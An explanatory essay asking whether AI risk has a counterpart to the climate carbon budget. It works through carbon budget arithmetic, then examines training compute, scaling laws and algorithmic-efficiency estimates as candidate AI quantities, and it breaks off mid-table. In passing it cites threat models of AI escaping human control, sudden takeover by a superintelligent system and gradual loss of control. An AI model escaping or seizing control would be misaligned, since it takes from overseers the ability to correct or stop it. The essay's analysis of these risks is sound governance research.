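# Whether AI risk has an analogue of the cumulative carbon budget

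## What is the carbon budget, and why can one be set?

A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit while keeping global warming below a chosen limit with a stated probability. The remaining budget is the part of that total left at a given date. Climate scientists usually count both in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide (GtCO2) and measure warming against the average temperature of 1850–1900. The most commonly cited limit is 1.5 °C, because governments pledged in the 2015 Paris Agreement to hold warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C.

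The budget translates a temperature, which nobody controls directly, into an amount of carbon dioxide, which power stations, cars and farms emit and governments can count. Whether any quantity could serve the same purpose for the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on why carbon dioxide can do so for warming. The reasons are more specific than the simple idea of a budget suggests.

### From a yearly rate to a total

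Emissions are a flow, measured in tonnes per year, and governments can set a climate target as a flow too, such as halving today's emissions by 2040. Such a target doesn't determine how much the world warms, because countries could meet it by cutting steadily from the start or by delaying for a decade and then cutting all at once. Delaying would put far more carbon dioxide into the air by 2040 and leave the world warmer.

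In 2009, research groups led by Myles Allen, Damon Matthews and Malte Meinshausen published papers finding that the warming carbon dioxide causes is nearly proportional to the total emitted so far, which made cumulative emissions a better target. *Balancing a budget or running a deficit?* (Asayama, Hulme and Markusson, 2021) traces the carbon budget to this finding and describes how it shifted the focus from annual emissions to total emissions over time.

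Because warming depends on total emissions, a tonne emitted this year uses as much of the budget as a tonne emitted in 2045. Delaying cuts therefore leaves less of the budget for later years, even if the later cuts are steep. Slowing emissions postpones the date when the budget runs out, but it doesn't make the budget any larger. To stop warming at any temperature, people have to bring net carbon dioxide emissions down to roughly zero. If emissions held steady at a tenth of today's level, they would still add to the warming, at a tenth of today's rate.

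The transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE) is the warming caused by each 1,000 GtCO2 emitted. A carbon budget is essentially the allowed warming divided by the TCRE, which gives an amount of carbon dioxide.

### Working out what is left

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) sets out the arithmetic for 1.5 °C. This annual update, published in June 2026, follows the methods of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

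| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Temperature limit | 1.50 °C |
| Less human-caused warming so far (average of 2016–2025) | 1.24 °C |
| Less further warming expected from everything other than carbon dioxide | 0.10 °C |
| Warming left for carbon dioxide to cause | 0.16 °C |
| Divided by a TCRE of 0.45 °C per 1,000 GtCO2 | about 360 GtCO2 |
| Less emissions from the middle to the end of 2016–2025 | 213 GtCO2 |
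| Less an allowance for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost | 7 GtCO2 |
| Remaining budget from the start of 2026, as published | 130 GtCO2 |

The calculation subtracts 213 Gt because the 360 Gt run from the start of 2021, and the world had used up 213 Gt of them by the end of 2025. They run from that date because the calculation starts from warming averaged over a decade, which describes the decade's midpoint, rather than from the 1.37 °C of human-caused warming in the single year 2025.

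Subtracting 220 from 360 gives 140, not 130, but the discrepancy is presumably due to rounding. Without rounding the 360, the printed inputs give 355.6 Gt, or about 136 Gt after the subtractions. Forster and colleagues round every published budget to the nearest 10 Gt, which would still give 140. But the inputs are rounded too, and at this TCRE a hundredth of a degree corresponds to 22 Gt. A difference much too small to show in two decimal places is enough to bring the result below 135 Gt, which rounds to 130.

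At the 2025 rate of 42 Gt a year, 130 Gt would last a little more than three years, into 2029. Forster and colleagues also estimate from temperature alone when warming will reach 1.5 °C. If it continues from 1.37 °C at its recent pace of 0.27 °C per decade, it will get there around 2030. They don't expect the two dates to match exactly, because other gases and particles also warm and cool the planet.

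A second estimate comes from the Global Carbon Project, an international network of researchers. Every year it publishes an account of how much carbon dioxide human activity releases and how much of it ends up in the air, the oceans and the land. The Project calls this account the "global carbon budget", which is confusing because it records flows and doesn't set an allowance. (Asayama and colleagues would prefer "historical carbon cycle budget".) Each edition also comes with an estimate of the remaining allowance. The announcement of the latest edition, *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (10 November 2026), puts the amount left for 1.5 °C at 150 Gt, less than four years of emissions at the current rate.

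That is 20 Gt more than the June figure, but the comparison depends on the start date, and the announcement describes the 150 Gt only as what is left "now". The previous edition, *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), first went out for discussion in November 2025 and gave 170 Gt from the beginning of 2026 for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. If the new edition also counts from the start of the following year, its 150 Gt run from January 2027. The Project expects the world to emit 43.3 Gt in 2026, which would reduce the 130 Gt of Forster and colleagues to about 87 Gt by then. The gap between the two estimates would therefore be about 60 Gt.

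The older pair of figures, 130 Gt and 170 Gt, can be compared more directly because they have the same start date and probability. They differ by about a year of the world's emissions, even though the two groups that produced them share some members and worked from much the same science.

### The physics that makes a budget possible

This arithmetic only works because warming from carbon dioxide depends almost entirely on cumulative emissions. That relationship comes from several features of the oceans, the land and the gas itself, including two near-cancellations that could easily not have occurred.

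A tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same amount of warming whether it is emitted early or late, so warming rises with total emissions in a roughly straight line. Asayama and colleagues explain that this happens because two effects roughly offset each other. As emissions accumulate, the oceans and land absorb a smaller share of each new tonne, so more of it stays in the air, which on its own would make later tonnes cause more warming. But the more carbon dioxide the air already holds, the less extra heat each additional amount traps.

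A carbon budget requires the same total emissions to produce about the same warming whether people emit them quickly or slowly, and whether most come at the beginning or at the end. Climate models agree closely on this across many different scenarios for future emissions. If warming depended on the path, every possible emissions history would have its own budget. A budget doesn't require warming to rise in a straight line with total emissions. If warming followed a known curve instead, scientists could still read off the total at which it reaches 1.5 °C. A straight line makes the calculation much easier, because they can subtract the warming so far from the limit and divide what is left by a single number.

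A cumulative budget also requires the warming to last. Oceans and land absorb about half of each year's carbon dioxide emissions, but the warming persists for centuries to a millennium unless someone removes the carbon dioxide. Emissions from 1950 therefore still count in full. Methane stays in the air for about a decade, so the budget covers only carbon dioxide, not greenhouse gases in general.

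The budget also depends on the zero emissions commitment, which is the further warming or cooling expected after emissions stop. If much more warming were expected, a world that used exactly its budget and then stopped emitting would still exceed the limit, so the budget would have to be smaller. The ocean is still warming slowly in response to the past century and a half of heating, and as it warms it draws less heat away from the surface, which raises surface temperatures. It also continues to absorb carbon dioxide from the air, which lowers them. Asayama and colleagues report that these effects nearly cancel, so temperature stays about constant for several centuries. Individual models put the commitment on either side of zero. The table above omits it because Forster and colleagues in effect set it to zero.

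After emissions stop, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air falls, but the temperature does not fall with it. Warming therefore tracks cumulative emissions rather than the stock of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which is the amount there at a given moment after additions and losses.

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on global temperature wherever it comes from. The gas mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from a cement works in India warms the planet as much as one from a forest fire in Brazil. A single budget can therefore cover the whole world, and governments can divide it up or let emitters trade shares of it.

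Agreeing on which tonnes to count is harder. Forster and colleagues report that their estimate of greenhouse gas emissions in 2023 is 10.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent higher than the total from national governments. Most of the difference concerns land. Governments count the extra growth of managed forests as a removal, including growth that happens only because there is more carbon dioxide in the air, while the scientists treat it as a natural process. Land use over the past decade took up 3.8 Gt of carbon dioxide a year by the governments' accounting but released about 5 Gt a year by the scientists'. A country that used its own inventory to measure itself against a share of the 130 Gt would be comparing figures based on different accounting.

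### How firm the number is

The relation between emissions and warming is to some extent a fact of geophysics, but the size of the remaining budget is much less so. Asayama and colleagues observe that activists often treat the budget itself as such a fact, a magic number that leaves no room for political fudging.

Someone has to choose the temperature limit, because physics doesn't determine what it should be. Friedlingstein and colleagues give remaining budgets of 170 Gt for 1.5 °C, 525 Gt for 1.7 °C and 1,055 Gt for 2 °C, or roughly 4, 12 and 25 years of emissions at the 2025 rate. They estimate that each 180 Gt or so brings another 0.1 °C, so raising the 1.5 °C limit by a tenth of a degree would more than double the remaining budget. (A TCRE of 0.45 °C would imply about 220 Gt; the lower figure probably reflects the extra warming from other gases that accompanies higher carbon dioxide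 emissions.)

Setting a carbon budget also requires choosing how much risk to accept. The 130 Gt budget gives a 50% chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), a public page built on the data of Forster and colleagues, puts the budget for an 83% chance at 30 Gt from the start of 2026, which the world will use up before the end of that year.

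These percentages reflect only uncertainty about the TCRE. When Forster and colleagues add the uncertainty about the zero emissions commitment, other gases and feedbacks that the models represent poorly, some of the budgets for low temperature limits and high probabilities come out negative, which means the world has already emitted more than those budgets allow.

The largest uncertainty in the budget comes from emissions other than carbon dioxide. The published budgets assume that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane emissions by about 50%, nitrous oxide by about 20% and sulphur dioxide by about 80%. Depending on how well these efforts go, the budget could be around 200 Gt higher or lower, according to Forster and colleagues. That is more than the entire remaining budget for 1.5 °C. Sulphur dioxide, unlike the other two, has a cooling effect, because it forms particles that reflect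 sunlight. Most of these particles come from burning the same fuels that produce the carbon dioxide, so giving up fossil fuels would also remove this cooling, which Asayama and colleagues put at about 0.5 °C, possibly more.

Revisions to the estimates can change the budget by more than a year of emissions does. The world emitted about 42 Gt in 2025, yet the budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C was 130 Gt both before and after that year. Climate Change Tracker explains that human-caused warming had risen less than scientists expected. Over a longer period, revisions have lowered the budget. It fell by 370 Gt between the IPCC's estimate, which ran from 2020, and the one that runs from 2026. Emissions account for about 250 Gt of that drop, and most of the rest, around 100 Gt, came from better models of the cooling particles.

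Estimates of past emissions also change. According to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), the latest Global Carbon Project report raised its figures for historical fossil emissions by around 0.3 Gt a year, largely because new research found that cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide than previously thought.

These uncertainties matter a great deal for estimating whether the 1.5 °C budget runs out in 2028 or 2032. So little of the budget is left that errors that were tolerable when it stood at 500 Gt are now as large as the budget itself. But the uncertainty is about the size of the budget, not whether one exists. No plausible revision would let the world go on emitting indefinitely or make a tonne emitted later count for less than a tonne emitted now.

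### Overshoot, and taking carbon back out

To a limited extent, people can exceed the carbon budget and make up for it later. Overshoot means letting warming pass the chosen limit and then bringing it back down. Because the warming does not fade by itself on any useful timescale, people must remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit to bring it down. They can do that by growing forests, or with newer methods such as turning plant matter into charcoal that locks the carbon away.

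For 1.5 °C this has become the main plan. The United Nations Emissions Gap Report of October 2026 includes a scenario with the lowest overshoot considered possible. Warming in that scenario peaks at 1.7–1.8 °C around mid-century and returns below 1.5 °C by 2100, according to *New Emissions Gap Report lays out emission cuts needed* (2026), a summary by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), which led two of the chapters. This would require global emission cuts of 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, along with growing amounts of carbon removal. *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026), from the German public broadcaster's ZDFheute, adds a cut of 69% by 2040, with all three cuts measured from 2025, and reports that countries have planned cuts of at most 8% by 2030 and 15% by 2035.

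At a TCRE of 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt of CO2, lowering the temperature by 0.2 or 0.3 °C through removal alone would require taking out roughly 440 to 670 Gt, or ten to fifteen years of present emissions. Cuts in methane would help, so this is an upper range for the removal needed, not a forecast. The Global Carbon Project reports that the newer removal methods currently offset less than 30 minutes of a year's fossil emissions, or about 2 million tonnes. Forests remove much more, but new and regrown forest offsets only around half of what permanent deforestation releases.

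Using removals to make up for exceeding the budget also assumes that removing a tonne of carbon dioxide cools the planet by as much as emitting a tonne warmed it. Forster and colleagues think this likely holds when the excess is small. Some model studies find that it holds less well for larger amounts, so the further the world exceeds the budget, the lower the chance that removing the excess will bring the temperature back to the limit.

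Asayama and colleagues worry instead about how the option of repaying later affects the people who are supposed to keep to the budget. A government can include future carbon removal in its plans and present them as balanced while it emits more than the budget allows. The limit then depends less on geophysics and more on human discretion. They suspect that politicians, who have stronger reasons to avoid blame than to be consistent, will find it easier to live with a permanent deficit than to admit they have missed the target. Unlike a public budget, the carbon budget has no treasury to manage it and no creditors to demand repayment.

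## What would an AI quantity have to do to support a budget?

A carbon budget is possible because of how carbon dioxide behaves, so an AI budget would need a quantity that behaves in much the same way. The obvious candidates come from how developers build and run AI systems.

Most current AI systems are built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. During training, computers run the model on huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust those numbers to improve its output. Inference means running the trained model, for instance to answer a question or write software. A developer might train a model over a few months, and customers might then run it billions of times.

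Training and inference both take computation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to produce a model. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) would occupy 1,000 chips for nearly four months if each chip did 10¹⁵ operations a second. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy 100,000 of these chips for the same time.

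FLOP measure the computation used to train a model, not how capable the model is. Frontier capability is what the most capable existing system can do, such as write software or design proteins. Researchers judge it by testing which tasks models can complete.

### Five conditions

Suppose someone proposes training compute, the amount of AI in use or frontier capability as the counterpart of cumulative emissions. A finite budget follows only if the quantity meets five conditions, all of which carbon dioxide meets at least roughly:

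- Contributions add up across developers. If a company in California and another in Hangzhou each add one unit, the world has two more units.
- Contributions persist. A unit added in 2026 still counts in full decades later, unless someone deliberately removes it.
- Order and timing make no difference. The same total does about the same harm whether developers rush to it or spread it over thirty years.
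- Each unit does about the same harm, whoever adds it and whatever they add it to.
- People can measure the total, and they know roughly how much harm a given total does.

Requiring equal harm per unit is slightly too strict, because a budget would work as well if harm followed a known curve as the total grew. But a budget stops making sense when a unit's harm depends on which model it goes into.

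Because an AI catastrophe hasn't happened, "harm" here has to mean an added chance of one, which is hard to measure. Climate scientists can check their estimate of warming per tonne against more than a century of thermometer readings, but AI researchers have no comparable record. Even if a regulator counted every FLOP in the world, they still wouldn't know what chance of catastrophe the total added up to. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a blog essay that appears to date from 2023, lists measurability among the differences between the two problems, saying that global warming is objectively measurable whereas AI capabilities and especially AI risks are not.

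Suppose some developers do 100 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each and another developer does one run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so the total is the same in both cases. If training compute worked like carbon dioxide, the 100 small models would together be about as dangerous as the large one, just as 100 small power stations warm the planet as much as one large station with the same total emissions. But if the large model can do dangerous things that the small ones can't do even together, total training compute is the wrong quantity to budget.

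### Total, stock and maximum

A sum is only one way to combine many contributions into a single number. In the table, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the training compute of each run so far. The stock figures assume that developers finish one small model a month and withdraw every model, small or large, after ten months in service.

| Quantity | Formula | 100 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP | One run of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
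| Cumulative total | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| Current stock, at its highest | previous stock + additions − losses | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| Running maximum | the largest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |

Of these, only the cumulative total produces a finite budget. It never falls, and every run adds to it, so any ceiling leaves a definite amount that developers can still use.

Like a total, the running maximum never falls and doesn't depend on the order of the runs, but contributions to it don't add up. Once someone has trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, further runs of that size leave the maximum unchanged. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP on the maximum would rule out any larger run but allow any number of smaller ones, so developers could work below it forever without using any of it up.

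The current stock does add up across developers, but it doesn't persist. If one small model arrives each month and each stays in service for ten months, at most ten are in service at once, so the stock peaks at 10²⁶ FLOP. The peak depends on timing, and would reach 10²⁷ FLOP if the developers finished all 100 models in the same month. In every version of the example, the stock is back to zero ten months after the last run, while the total and the maximum stay the same.

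### Why methane has no finite budget

Methane, which chemical reactions in the air break down after about a decade on average, is a stock of this kind. Imagine a gas field that leaks 1 million tonnes a year. The amount in the air grows at first, but the more there is, the more breaks down each year. Once the field's methane reaches about 10 million tonnes, roughly a tenth of it disappears annually, which matches what the field adds, and the amount stops growing. In general:

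steady stock = yearly emissions × average lifetime

The field has emitted 100 million tonnes of methane after a century and 200 million after two, yet the amount in the air is about 10 million tonnes on both dates. No finite total of emissions corresponds to that level. Holding methane there requires a limit on the yearly rate, and operators can emit at that rate indefinitely.

A limit on the total would also not account for timing. If the field released its first 100 million tonnes in a single year, the amount in the air would jump to nearly ten times the steady level, then fall below 40 million tonnes about ten years later.

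Temperature doesn't follow the stock of methane exactly, because the ocean warms slowly and steady emissions keep raising the temperature slightly. Still, halving methane emissions reverses some of the warming that methane has caused, whereas halving carbon dioxide emissions only slows further warming.

If the danger from AI came from the systems in service at any one time, and developers kept retiring old ones, the suitable limit would be on the rate of adding systems, just as methane suits a limit on the rate of emissions. The world could keep adding systems at some safe rate without ever reaching a total at which it had to stop.

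### Two meanings of "budget"

So far "budget" has meant a finite amount that follows from how the harm works. The word also commonly means an emissions allowance that an authority assigns to a country, company or facility for a set period. *Carbon budget*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE, gives both meanings.

IEEE treats a regulator's yearly allowance and the physical carbon budget as sharing a logic, since in both cases a tonne emitted today leaves less for later. For the allowance, this holds only within the year, because the regulator can issue a fresh one every January, whereas nothing renews the amount of carbon dioxide that will bring the world to 1.5 °C. Yearly allowances therefore keep warming below that limit only if their sum stays within the physical total. Physics also doesn't determine how to share out that total. IEEE lists several methods, including equal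 shares per person and shares based on past emissions, ability to pay or responsibility for historical emissions, and notes that they give sharply different results.

An allowance need not be based on a physical total. A city can license 10,000 taxis without believing that one more would cause a disaster. Similarly, governments could allow AI developers a combined 10²⁷ FLOP of training a year. Developers could divide that amount, trade it and run out of it, so it would be a budget in the ordinary sense. It might be a good policy if it gave safety researchers more time.

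The allowance would not, however, show how much training the world can safely do. Governments would have to defend the figure by weighing costs against benefits, and they could reasonably raise it the following year. The allowance would also permit either the 100 small runs or the single large one. Whether that is sensible flexibility or a dangerous gap depends on how training causes harm, which setting an allowance does not establish.

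### What writers comparing climate and AI say about accumulation

People have compared AI with climate change for years, mostly to draw lessons about politics. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton contrasted the two, saying that the answer to climate change was obvious ("just stop burning carbon") but that it was not at all clear what to do about AI (Fortune, 2023). The climate remedy is obvious partly because scientists have identified the quantity that people need to stop adding to.

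*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* comes closest to proposing such a quantity for AI. It compares the level of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere to the level of AI capability. Each is a single channel through which many causes lead to many harms. Transport, rice farming and cement production raise the level of greenhouse gases, while more spending, better training techniques and custom chips raise AI capability.

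But these levels build up differently. Two countries that emit the same amount put twice as much carbon dioxide into the air as one, whereas two developers that reach the same capability do not produce a system twice as capable. The essay identifies a channel that the two cases share, which is a weaker similarity than having totals that add up in the same way.

The same essay also predicts that most harms from AI will grow step by step with capability, with one big exception at the unknown point where AI could escape human control. It argues that targets are arbitrary for both climate and AI, whether the limit is 2 °C of warming or a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). This is only half right for climate, because a chosen temperature limit translates into a rough number of tonnes that can be emitted. A limit of a trillion parameters isn't based on a similar calculation,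 because nobody knows what level of danger it corresponds to.

Other comparisons don't depend on anything in AI accumulating. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* calls AI "climate change on steroids", because its risks are global, possibly irreversible and much closer in time. It borrows economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even an unlikely catastrophe can justify strong policy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws lessons in international cooperation from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. A short forum post, *What AI Governance Can Learn from Climate*, uses the same treaty to recommend measurable thresholds.

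Writers disagree about whether AI risk resembles climate change in having a point of no return. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, likens climate tipping points to the moment when AI systems begin to improve themselves. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner writes that people came to see the 1.5 °C target as a cliff edge, although the science pointed to many separate thresholds at different temperatures. The campaigner suspects that AI has no clear point at which it turns dangerous either.

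The campaigner also notes that climate change has billions of emitters, while AI has a handful of leading developers. Almost no single emitter makes a noticeable difference to the climate, so only the sum is worth limiting. But with so few leading AI developers, one of them might make a large difference on its own.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses a risk that builds up, but measures the buildup in years. It treats climate change as a "state risk", one that grows for as long as the world is exposed to it, and contrasts it with the risk from the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It estimates that delaying that arrival by a year would lower the AI risk by about 1% and raise the risk from natural disasters by only 0.0001%. This is useful for thinking about delay, but a carbon budget is measured in emissions, so a year with high emissions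 uses far more of it than a year with low ones.

The fullest treatment of accumulation is a philosophical paper, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). It contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a very powerful system causes abruptly, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions such as disinformation, cyberattacks and the erosion of trust gradually weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

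Accumulating AI disruptions fail most of the conditions for a budget, though they sound like greenhouse gases building up in the air. The disruptions have no common unit, and nobody knows how many disinformation campaigns equal one attack on a power grid. They also amplify one another, so the harm each does depends on what came before it. Institutions may recover between shocks, in which case some of the accumulated damage disappears over time. Kasirzadeh leaves setting the critical threshold to other work and suggests updating it regularly as AI and society change.

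*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) defines accumulative AI risk as risk that develops through the "repetition, ordering, persistence, or feedback" of people's everyday interactions with AI. Carbon dioxide also persists. But if ordering contributes to the risk, the same number of conversations can do different amounts of harm depending on their order, and no single total is safe for every order.

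Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, rates six risks on seven dimensions, one of which is "linearity". Chin calls a risk linear if it follows a fairly direct chain of events, and non-linear if it arises from interactions and feedback. This draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that small failures can combine into disasters in complex, tightly connected systems. Linearity in this sense is not a measure of proportionality, meaning whether twice as much AI does twice as much harm.

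Chin therefore rates a sudden takeover by one superintelligent system as linear, even though its harm wouldn't be proportional to any amount of AI. Gradual loss of control, which comes closer to accumulation, counts as non-linear. Chin cites the Flash Crash of 2010 as a precedent. Traders had adopted automated systems over several years, but the harm didn't grow in proportion to their use. US share prices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour, and the fall briefly wiped out almost $1 trillion.

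Chin describes only one of the six risks, environmental damage from data centres that run on fossil fuels, as "realized cumulatively over time", with no single event that sets off the harm. That risk does not depend on what AI systems can do, and the carbon budget already covers it.

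## Can training compute be the quantity?

Training compute looks like the natural counterpart of emitted carbon dioxide. The FLOP in two training runs add up exactly, even if the runs are on different continents, and nobody can undo them. They also come from large, expensive machines that a government can find.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost, but a chip that is busy with one job can't do another, and its owner can refuse to let anyone else use it. A computer big enough to train a leading model contains tens of thousands of chips and draws as much power as tens of thousands of American homes, which makes it hard to hide. A single company manufactures most of the world's most advanced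 AI chips. The paper compares compute to uranium, another physical input that governments can track more easily than the knowledge of how to use it.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a later law journal article from the Institute for Law & AI, adds a practical advantage. Developers work out how much compute a training run will need when they plan it, so a rule based on compute can apply before the model exists, but the model's capabilities can't be tested until someone has paid to train it. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and an inspector could check a developer's figures against the bills.

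The article notes that, in practice, the industry has no standard way to measure training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, in which a model learns from a broad range of data. They leave out test runs and fine-tuning, which is a later, shorter round of training on selected material. Companies also keep their figures secret. There appears to be no public estimate of the training compute behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, or the other leading closed models of 2026, whose developers don't release the parameters. But governments could set a standard and require disclosure, so these problems don't rule out a budget.

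Training compute also correlates with capability. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, and companies kept paying for it because larger runs produced better models. That correlation isn't enough for a budget, which also requires each FLOP to add about the same amount of risk wherever and whenever someone uses it.

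### Why small runs do not add up to a large one

The relation between compute and performance comes from scaling laws. To find one, researchers train a series of models of increasing size with the same recipe and measure how badly each predicts text it hasn't seen. The results usually fit a formula of this kind:

prediction error = floor + a ÷ (training compute)^α

The floor is the error that no amount of compute removes, a is a constant, and the exponent α sets how fast the rest of the error falls. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 for small versions of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes 19% of the error above the floor, and 100 times removes 35%. The paper also cites an earlier study that found an exponent of 0.154, which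 would mean that 100 times the compute removes about half of the error above the floor.

The 100 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP and the single run of 10²⁷ use the same total compute and the same recipe. Each small run starts from scratch and stops at the same point on the curve, so the hundredth model is about as good as the first. The large run gets further along the curve because it trains a larger model on more data, whereas the small runs use most of their compute to learn the same basic things. Developers have no standard way to merge the 100 small models into the one that the large run would have produced.

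The difference also shows up in tests of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. On this scale the original GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Within a family of models that share a recipe, they fit this relation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

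The average value of k is 0.168, so multiplying compute by 100 adds about 0.77 to the score, about three-quarters of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Repeating a small run 100 times does not raise the highest score.

Some abilities seem to appear only when a training run is large enough. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early models in the GPT-3 series scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A hundred runs of 10²¹ FLOP would use five times that much in total, but on this evidence each of the resulting models would still score close to zero. Critics reply that such jumps come partly from marking answers as either right or wrong, which hides gradual improvement. Even if they are right, the improvement depends on the size of each run rather than on their total.

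Small runs do contribute to later models. Developers learn from them which methods work, and a finished model can write or filter training data for the next one. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it imitated and took only 3% of the compute to train.

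These benefits can be large, but they aren't proportional to FLOP. A small experiment may reveal a technique that every later run uses, while developers may learn very little from a large run. Distillation also makes it hard to add up the compute. If the larger model's training is counted once, the models that imitate it add very little to the total, but if it is counted again for every imitation, the same FLOP are counted many times.

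Past data provide little evidence about whether capability depends on cumulative training compute or on the largest training run, because the two rose together. According to the Institute for Law & AI article, training compute for notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At 4.5-fold annual growth, the latest year accounts for about 78% of the cumulative total. The total can therefore look like a good guide to capability even if capability depends on the largest run.

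If governments capped the total FLOP that developers could ever use for training, a company that wanted the most capable model would put as much of its share as possible into one run. If danger comes with capability, the cap would encourage the most dangerous use of the remaining compute, an incentive that a carbon budget doesn't create.

### The largest run, and a yardstick that shrinks

Limiting the size of the largest training run avoids that problem. Developers can't use up such a limit as they would a budget, but it might still separate safe runs from unsafe ones. That would require a run of a given size to produce about the same capability whenever it took place.

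It doesn't, because developers keep finding better algorithms and better data, and so need less compute to reach a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ rᵗ

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If r is 3, someone can reach it with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years. If r is 6, they need only about 4.6 × 10²³. Carbon dioxide would behave like this if a tonne emitted next year caused three or six times as much warming as a tonne emitted now.

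Researchers disagree widely about r. The usual figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023, also led by Anson Ho. In their December 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues got 6. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much compute alone raises capability, then attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods and data. That remainder was 0.297 points a year, which gives r = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. The result depends heavily on which family is used. Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and each family contains only four models.

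*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports much faster change. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. For each of a series of capability levels, MIRI identified the models that reached the level with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median across levels is a 16-fold fall per year, and the weighted average is about 60-fold. After taking other studies into account, MIRI's overall estimate for the following year is 20-fold.

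Those lines run through very few models, and the results for single levels range from 2 to almost 30,000. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of Ho's December paper, argued in the comments on the full post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, that the result depended heavily on two models trained inefficiently with a lot of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. A rerun without them gave 44 instead of about 60 and left the median at 16. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about the two models, but still thought such a wide range of results showed that the method was unreliable.

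The two sides disagreed less about the number than about the method. Shah agreed that 3 was too low. Taking the post's data at face value, he predicted that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an efficient model from September 2025, would fall about 13-fold within a year. He added that this figure would overstate the kind of progress he cared about.

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figure is for catch-up, which is how quickly later developers can reproduce a capability that someone has already reached. Those developers can distil the leading model, and they know the goal is achievable. Frontier progress is the increase in the highest capability that comes from better methods, and developers at the frontier have nobody to copy. Catch-up is the relevant rate for a compute ceiling meant to keep a known capability out of reach, because later developers can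 reproduce that capability while staying below the ceiling.

Gundlach and colleagues doubt that any single rate exists. The 2024 study implied that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of that gain, Gundlach's team trained small Transformers, removed modern improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed to reach the same error. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, raised efficiency less than tenfold at small sizes.

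They then compared Transformers with LSTMs over a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one error level and 29 times as efficient at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. Extending the curves to 2023 training runs gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. Two changes accounted for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale: the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from developers applying a few good ideas in ever larger runs.

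Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so their results must be extrapolated some five orders of magnitude to reach the training runs they are meant to explain. The experiments also didn't test improvements in data, which the same post argues may account for most of the progress. Its author guesses that the rate of progress is 10 times a year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Stated range | Needed after three years for what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today |
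|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | no yearly range | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
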